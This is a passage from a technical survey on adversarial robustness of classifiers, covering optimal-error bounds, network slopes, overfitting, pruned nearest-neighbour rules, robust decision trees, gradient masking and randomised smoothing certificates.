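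Estimates like these are on average too low for the full distribution, because the classifier that is best for a particular sample makes no more errors on it than the classifier that is best overall, and usually makes fewer. Pydi and Jog also warn that it would be unreasonable to expect a classifier to be perfectly robust against very strong attacks.

To see how much the estimate depends on the sample, they replaced each image with a cloud of Gaussian noise centred on it. With their strongest noise, the error on CIFAR-10 at radius 3 is at least 25% instead of zero. This assumption is extreme, because the standard deviation of the noise is half the average distance between images of the two classes. Even without an attacker, that would cause 16% errors between two images at the average distance. The true minimum error could lie anywhere in a wide range.

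The comparison is less conclusive for cross-entropy. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the cross-entropy of trained networks with the lowest possible value on several datasets, and found that robust training falls short of the optimum at larger radii. At radii where perturbation sets overlap, the optimal score for this loss may have to be discontinuous, so part of the gap could arise because the networks' slope is limited. Comparing total losses does not show how large that part is.

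*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the calculation of the lowest error to more than two classes. Links between pairs of images are then not enough. Suppose the attacker can turn three images from three classes into the same image. The probabilities of the three labels there add up to at most 1, but considering only pairs would allow each label a probability of one half, for a total of 1.5. Dai and colleagues therefore use a hypergraph, in which one link can join several images. The full calculation needs too much computation in practice, so they also use less demanding versions that give a range for the lowest error. They too compare trained classifiers with the optimum on benchmark datasets and analyse the gap.

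### How steep trained networks are

Yang and colleagues also measured the slopes of trained networks. For each test image, they searched the perturbation set for the point where the change in the network's outputs, divided by the change in the image, was largest. They then averaged these ratios over the test images. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at r = 0.031, under a 10-step PGD attack. The last column is calculated from the gaps they report between training and test accuracy.

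| Training method | Measured slope | Test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack | Training accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 426 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% |
| TRADES | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% |
| TRADES with dropout | 8.1 | 84.7% | 52.3% | 78.8% |

Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the image. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which often helps it generalise. All the figures come from single training runs in 2020, so they do not indicate the best accuracy today. A stronger attack lowered the accuracy of most networks by another 1 to 5 percentage points.

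The more robust networks tend to have gentler slopes. We should expect this, because Yang and colleagues measured the slope inside the perturbation sets, where a good score is nearly constant. A network that has to approximate a jump must be steep between these sets, where they did not measure the slope.

Slope is also a poor predictor of robustness. Gradient regularisation and adversarial training produce almost the same slope, but adversarial training gives twice the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, one TRADES network had a slope of 2,145 and an adversarially trained network had a slope of 288, yet their accuracies under attack were 79.9% and 82.3%. One reason may be that rescaling a network's outputs changes its slope but not the labels it assigns.

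The training accuracy is more informative about the role of continuity. The adversarially trained network computes a continuous function, yet under attack it correctly classifies 93.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 43.5% of the test images. If continuity were the main problem, we would expect the network to fail on the training images as well.

### Networks trained on data with a known optimum

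We do not know the best classifier for the full distribution of real photographs. Richardson and Weiss avoided this problem by fitting a probability model to each class of a real dataset and drawing new images from the models. Each model is a mixture of many Gaussians, which are broad in a few directions and thin in all the others. Since the probability densities are known, we know that the classifier with the lowest ordinary error is the one that chooses the class with the higher density. They built 12 problems with faces, such as smiling or not smiling, and 3 with handwritten digits.

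The robustness of this optimal classifier depends on the thickness of the pieces. If all of them are equally thin, the decision boundary runs about halfway between the classes, and only a large change can take an image across it. If one class is thin where the other is broad, a tiny change is enough. For example, if both classes are Gaussian on a line with mean 0 and standard deviations 0.01 and 1, the boundary lies at ±0.03, so a change of 0.03 can flip the label of almost any example of the thin class. The optimal score, the log-odds, is continuous here. Richardson and Weiss use such asymmetric cases to argue against Szegedy and colleagues' early explanation, since attacks succeed even though the boundary is smooth.

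They therefore made two versions of the data, one asymmetric and one symmetric, and measured how large a change an attacker needs to flip the optimal classifier's label. For male and female faces, this change had an average Euclidean length of 0.9 in the asymmetric version and 3.3 in the symmetric one. They then trained ordinary convolutional networks, without adversarial training, on the symmetric data, where a robust and accurate classifier is known to exist. For comparison, they also trained linear and RBF support vector machines, which are fitted to separate the classes by a wide margin. The linear machine has a flat boundary, and the RBF machine computes its score as a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on training images.

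| Problem (symmetric data) | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear machine | RBF machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The numbers are the average lengths of the changes that flipped a label, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. In all 15 problems the network was accurate but easier to fool than the optimal classifier. Making the network wider or deeper, or training it on up to a million images, did not make it noticeably more robust.

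The RBF machine also has a continuous score and was trained on the same images as the network, but fooling it took changes more than twice as large on the face problems in the table. Continuity therefore cannot explain why the network is fragile here. The training method and the type of function it tends to produce are more plausible causes.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The RBF machine was less accurate than the network on several face problems, such as brown hair, where it scored 86% and the network scored 99%. Richardson and Weiss also used a strong standard attack on the networks but a simpler one on the support vector machines, although they got similar results when they repeated some of the experiments with the strong attack.

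They also trained networks with TRADES at several settings. Only one setting produced a robust network, and that network was much less accurate than either the optimal classifier or the RBF machine. So robust training also failed to find a classifier that is known to exist and does not need to be discontinuous. The methods ranked in the same order on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes as on the generated images. But the optimal classifier is unknown for these two datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the RBF machine was on average 7% less accurate than the network.

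### Data, training time and network size

The large difference in error between training and test images suggests that robust networks overfit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked an image classifier's error under a 10-step PGD attack with radius 8/255 throughout adversarial training. Shortly after they first reduced the learning rate, at epoch 100, the test error under attack was 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, even though the loss on the training images kept falling. The network has the same design and computes a continuous function at both times, so the increase of 8 percentage points is due only to the longer training.

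Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the overfitting with dropout. On SVHN, one TRADES network's accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and the gap between its training and test accuracy shrank from 33 to 8 points. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where dropout did not improve robustness under ordinary adversarial training. Part of the reduction in the TRADES gap there came from lower accuracy on the training images.

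More data may be a better remedy. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) analyse a problem in which a lack of data is the only obstacle. The two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and variance 1 in each of D coordinates. The learner has to estimate μ from n labelled examples, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to r. The best attack sets to zero every coordinate of the estimated mean that is smaller than r and reduces the others by r. With few examples, the best estimates are close to zero, so the attack removes most of the estimated mean.

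Bhagoji and colleagues derive a formula for the lowest error that any learning rule can achieve. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate of μ is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and r = 0.05. With 10 examples, the formula gives an error of about 0.1% without an attacker and 30% with one. With 100 examples, the error under attack falls to about 0.01%. The best score is linear in both cases, so a discontinuous one would do no better. A shortage of data, rather than continuity, can therefore leave an accurate classifier easy to attack.

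*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data, and argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well. Its experiments mostly use networks designed to keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1. In such a network, if one class leads by a large enough margin, no attack within the radius can change the label, so a guaranteed accuracy is easy to calculate. The emphasis on data is consistent with Richardson and Weiss's finding that a million images did not help, because they used ordinary training, which does not reward robustness.

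Network size also matters. In the 2017 experiments by Madry and colleagues, small networks collapsed to predicting a single class. Yang and colleagues compared two networks on MNIST. With adversarial training, the larger network was only slightly more accurate under attack, at 98.0% against 97.2%. With the strongest TRADES penalty, the difference was bigger, at 98.7% against 93.7%. But size is unlikely to explain most of the errors on CIFAR-10, since the same type of network reached 99.99% accuracy under attack once it was trained on the test images.

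A forced jump in the optimal predictor therefore does not explain the errors of trained networks on the standard image sets at the usual perturbation radii. We cannot determine from the measurements how much of the error is due to data, optimisation or network size, because these interact. For instance, a larger network may need more data, while a better training method may reduce the amount needed.

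With larger radii or less carefully selected images, an attack may change the true label. All the error rates above assume that it does not, because they count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label of the original image. Distances between images in a dataset cannot confirm this assumption, because a changed picture may look ambiguous to people even if the dataset contains nothing similar from another class. When Richardson and Weiss inspected their faces, changes with an average length below 1.5 were almost invisible, but at around 3 the pictures looked clearly different. If an attacker can produce pictures that people would classify differently from one another, the perturbation sets of different classes may meet, and the optimal score may have to jump. Yang and colleagues note that standard datasets are quite clean and mostly leave out pictures such as dogs that look like cats,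 so these datasets are poorly suited to measuring how much accuracy a classifier loses by being continuous in such cases.

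## Classifiers that can jump, and what they gain

Some common classifiers have no continuous score. A nearest-neighbour rule or a decision tree divides the input space into regions and gives each region one constant value, which jumps at the border of the next region. In the two-group example, a decision tree can therefore do what no continuous network can. For r = h, a tree that asks only whether u is at least 0, and outputs 2.197 or −2.197, reaches the minimum adversarial logistic risk of 0.325. For r − h = 0.1, two questions produce the levels −1.974, 0 and 1.974 and reach the minimum of 0.429. (Calculations for the two-group example are again original, not taken from the papers.)

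A jump has only a small advantage over a continuous score. At r = h, as calculated earlier, a ramp of slope L has 0.435/L more logistic risk than the jump and the same error rate under attack. The tree gets this advantage only if training puts the jump at 0. Because a tree can jump anywhere, its training could also put the jump in the middle of a group, which would help the attacker.

### Nearest neighbours

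The nearest-neighbour rule stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. A variant takes a majority vote among the k closest. With k = 1, the label changes halfway between neighbouring training examples that have different labels.

Label noise makes this rule very fragile. In the two-group example, a tenth of the stored examples on the right are labelled −1, and the rule assigns −1 to a small region around each of them. Given enough examples, every perturbation set contains regions with each label, so the error rate under attack approaches 100%, while the lowest possible rate is 10% for r up to h.

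Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, propose a remedy called adversarial pruning:

1. Link every two training examples that have different labels and are too close together, meaning about 2r apart or less.
2. Remove the smallest number of examples that leaves no links.
3. Apply the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule to the remaining examples.

With two labels, a standard matching algorithm solves the second step in time proportional to m√n, where m is the number of links and n is the number of examples. With three or more labels, solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy method finds a solution within a factor of two of the optimum.

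The links form the conflict graph described earlier, so the number of removed examples equals the smallest number of training errors that any classifier can make under attack. In a large sample from the two-group example with r ≤ h, pruning removes the tenth of each group that has the minority label. The label then changes halfway between the two innermost remaining examples. This point is close to 0, where the optimal score jumps at r = h. For r − h = 0.1, pruning removes about 19% of the examples, consistent with the lowest adversarial zero-one risk of 0.19.

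The table shows how pruning affected the k = 1 rule on five of the nine datasets Yang and colleagues tested. "Distance" is the average size of the smallest change that flips the label of a correctly classified test example, with all features scaled between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Examples kept | Accuracy without attack, before and after | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 98% | 95.0%, 95.0% | 0.137, 0.193 |
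| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 86% | 97.5%, 96.5% | 0.070, 0.097 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 100%, 75.0% | 0.090, 0.278 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 61% | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.075 |
| Half-moons | 57% | 92.0%, 84.0% | 0.058, 0.161 |

Pruning increased the distance on all nine datasets. Adversarial training, which here means adding attacked examples to the stored examples, reduced it on eight.

These distances are exact, which is rare in this field. Each region of a nearest-neighbour rule is a polyhedron, so a linear program can find its closest point to a given input. The closest of these points among all regions with a different label is the best possible attack. The same calculation works for a single decision tree. Forests and rules that use more neighbours (larger k) have too many regions to search in full, so Yang and colleagues search only 50 or 100 of them and may overestimate the distance.

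The results have two weaknesses. First, Yang and colleagues used the same pruning setting for all the datasets, and it was very strict for some. On the half-moons, pruning removed 43% of the examples, so at the corresponding radius no classifier could get more than 57% of the training set right under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get 50%. Second, they compressed each image to 25 numbers, and the attacker changes these numbers instead of the pixels, so we can't compare the distances with those for image networks.

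### When more data leads to the best classifier

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, prove a guarantee for pruning followed by a nearest-neighbour rule that holds for any distribution, provided that k grows more slowly than the number of examples. Under attacks of any smaller radius r − γ, the rule's accuracy eventually comes arbitrarily close to, or exceeds, the best accuracy possible at radius r. The margin γ is there because a finite sample may not locate the boundary precisely when two classes are exactly 2r apart, as in the two-group example when r = h.

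The target in both papers is the best classifier under attack. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri write in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that both papers implicitly assumed such a classifier exists, and that the existence theorem now justifies this assumption.

If the classes are more than 2r apart, the nearest-neighbour rule converges without pruning, even with k = 1. But some rules that become perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs still fail under attack. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give the example of a histogram classifier, which keeps cutting the input space into equal cells until no cell contains too many training examples, and then takes a majority vote in each cell. It labels empty cells −1 by default.

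Suppose the +1 examples lie between 0 and 0.25, the −1 examples lie between 0.5 and 1, the two labels are equally common, and r = 0.1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 contains no examples, so it is labeled −1. This puts the boundary at 0.25, the edge of the +1 group, and the attacker can push every +1 example above 0.15 across it, causing errors on 20% of all examples. A boundary anywhere between 0.35 and 0.4 would have been safe.

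More data can make a histogram classifier more vulnerable to attack, because its cells shrink and the empty ones move closer to the examples. On noiseless half-moons with r = 0.1, the histogram's accuracy under attack fell towards 50% as the training set grew, while the nearest-neighbour rule's accuracy rose towards 100%. With noisy half-moons and pruning, the histogram approached 70% and the nearest-neighbour rule 80%.

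Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorem gives no rate of convergence. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on nonparametric classification, derive one for a related classifier that also cuts the input space into cells. It fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell and predicts +1 where the polynomial is at least one half. The fitted polynomials need not agree at the border of two cells, so the label can jump there for no good reason, and smaller cells create more such borders. The remedy is to use larger cells when there is an attacker. If p(x) has β derivatives, the best cell width is of order

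n^(−1/(2β+D)) or r^(1/(β+1)), whichever is larger,

where D is again the number of input dimensions. For β = 1 and r = 0.01, the second term is 0.1, ten times the attack radius. In regression under attack, the corresponding term is only of order r, because a small jump in a predicted number does little harm. With these cells, the classifier reaches the best possible rate for the distributions that Zhang and colleagues consider. They assume that the data fill the whole input space and that p(x) is continuous, which excludes the two-group example.

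### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is feature 3 at most 0.4?" and assigns a label at the end of each path, called a leaf. The usual greedy training method picks the test that best separates the labels, splits the data by the result, and repeats this on each part. It does not account for how far the training examples lie from the threshold, so an attacker may be able to move many of them across it.

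*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) changes the algorithm to pick the question that gives the best separation after an attacker has moved examples near the threshold to whichever side makes the separation worst. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduces GROOT, a faster algorithm based on the same idea. GROOT is about a hundred times as fast as TREANT, an earlier robust method that accepts more general descriptions of the attacker.

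Greedy methods can still fail completely. Suppose the label is +1 when exactly one of two features is high. Any single split leaves both labels equally common on each side, so a greedy algorithm gains nothing from making it, although three splits would classify the data correctly. In an experiment with such data, Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found that GROOT and TREANT could not find any good splits.

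Vos and Verwer therefore search for the best tree of a given depth all at once. For a tree, the attacker's problem is simple, because all that matters is which leaves an example can reach. An example can go left at a question if its lowest possible feature value is at most the threshold, and right if its highest possible value is above it. It may be able to go both ways. It counts as an error if any leaf it can reach has the wrong label. The minimisation over trees and the maximisation over attacks thus become one minimisation,

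minimise over trees: the number of examples that can reach a leaf with the wrong label,

which standard solvers for integer programming or logical satisfiability can handle. The method needs no gradient of the worst-case loss, so the ties and weak attacks that complicate adversarial training do not arise.

They compared six versions of this method with GROOT and TREANT on eight datasets, with 30 minutes of computing time per tree. They used the matching calculation to find the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve under attack, then chose three radii per dataset at which the problem was neither trivial nor hopeless. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 69.2% for the worst of the eight methods to 73.5% for the best, an integer program that started from GROOT's tree.

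The improvement over greedy training is small because greedy trees are usually already good. Where Vos and Verwer could prove a tree optimal, GROOT's training accuracy under attack was at least 92% of the optimum in all cases but one, where it was about 87%. In some cases, trees only one or two levels deep came close to the limit for any classifier, so restricting the model to a few jumps reduced accuracy only slightly.

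The exact method does not scale to images. For most datasets, the solvers could prove optimality only up to depth 2, and the optimization problem grows with the number of distinct feature values. Vos and Verwer recommend the method for datasets of up to a few thousand examples with tens of features. A tree of depth 2 has at most three splits, so it would use at most three of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

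*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) also stays with tabular data, testing robust forests and boosted trees on six datasets with at most 10,000 examples each. Forests trained with GROOT or with a fast version of the 2019 splitting rule were clearly the most accurate for their training time. However, the methods that trained efficiently typically produced models that took long to verify. Exact verification time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. Exact verification is generally possible for trees, but it can become the slowest step.

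Switching to a second tree may protect against attacks designed for the first, but only if the attacker does not know which tree is in use, since each tree may have weaknesses of its own. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines many small trees that are almost equally accurate on a dataset. Attacks designed for the best tree worked less well on trees whose predictions differed more from that tree's.

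### Networks with discontinuous activations

Neural networks can also be discontinuous. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, a layer with values 1.00 and 0.99 outputs 1.00 and 0. If a tiny change to the input reverses their order, the layer outputs 0 and 1.00. The network's score can therefore jump wherever two values tie for kth largest, and Xiao and colleagues intend such ties to occur densely across the input space.

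These jumps are meant to make gradients useless to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues reported that their networks were more robust than ordinary ones in every test, with and without adversarial training. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) classifies the method as gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks without removing them. Attacks adapted to the method eliminated most of the reported gain.

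For example, rounding the score u − 1/2 down to a multiple of 0.001 produces a step function whose gradient is zero wherever it exists, so projected gradient descent never moves. Yet every input keeps the same label, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. An attacker can find which way to move just by comparing the scores of two inputs 0.01 apart.

Jumps in the optimal score separate regions where the score is constant or changes slowly, so an attacker gains little by moving an example within its region. Jumps scattered throughout a perturbation set don't help keep its label constant. Decision trees also have uninformative gradients, but the studies of trees above measured robustness using the leaves an attacker can reach rather than gradients, which would have revealed a hidden weakness.

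### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier, even one with many badly placed jumps, and removes the jumps by averaging. To classify an input x, it runs the base classifier on many copies of x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent label under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the smoothed label stays the same for every perturbation with Euclidean length less than

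R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two labels, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, a label with probability 0.9 has a guaranteed radius of 0.64, and one with probability 0.99 has a radius of 1.16.

The proof for two labels bounds how fast p_A can fall as the input moves. Among base classifiers with the same p_A at x, the probability falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. For this classifier, a move of length d lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half while d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since such a classifier exists, no larger radius would be valid without more information about the base classifier. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that information about how the probability changes near x can yield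 larger radii.

Suppose the base classifier predicts +1 for u ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, which is the best labelling in the two-group example for r ≤ h. After smoothing, the probability of +1 at u is Φ(u/σ). The jump becomes a smooth curve with a slope of at most 0.4/σ, but the label still changes at 0. The guaranteed radius at u is |u|, the distance to the boundary. So if the jump is in the right place, smoothing does not reduce accuracy, however large σ is.

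Smoothing can also repair a bad base classifier, such as the nearest-neighbour rule without pruning, which had an error rate near 100% under attack. In the middle of the right-hand group, with σ = 0.1, about 90% of the noisy copies get the label +1, so the smoothed label is +1 with a guaranteed radius of 0.128. The actual distance to the other label is several times as large, but the formula doesn't reflect this because it uses only the probability.

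Averaging also erases detail that may be real. On a line, if a region labelled +1 is surrounded by −1 and is narrower than 1.35σ, averaging changes the whole region's label to −1. A larger σ allows larger guaranteed radii but erases wider regions.

In high dimensions, the length of the noise becomes a problem. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is typically σ√3072, or about 55σ, while guaranteed radii are usually a few times σ. The base classifier therefore has to recognise images far more distorted than any the guarantee covers. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes two ways to achieve this: training the classifier from scratch with noise, or using denoised smoothing, which avoids that retraining. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) covers other methods, which combine smoothing with adversarial training or first reduce the number of input dimensions.

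The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a network and we have to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies (*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, 2021). If we accept a failure probability of 0.1% and all of 1,000 copies get the same label, we can guarantee a radius of 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 copies do, the radius rises only to 3.81σ. Smoothing is still widely used despite this limitation. For example, *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses it to protect privacy, on the grounds that a prediction that stays constant around an input reveals less about that input.

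The networks with a limited Lipschitz constant mentioned earlier offer a guarantee without sampling. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of work on these networks and measures them by certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack.

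Awasthi and colleagues point out that no classifier that uses both labels can guarantee a fixed radius at every input, so neither method can do so. At the boundary, p_A is one half and the guaranteed radius is zero. Both methods also get their guarantee by limiting how fast a score can change, so they cannot exactly match a discontinuous optimal score.
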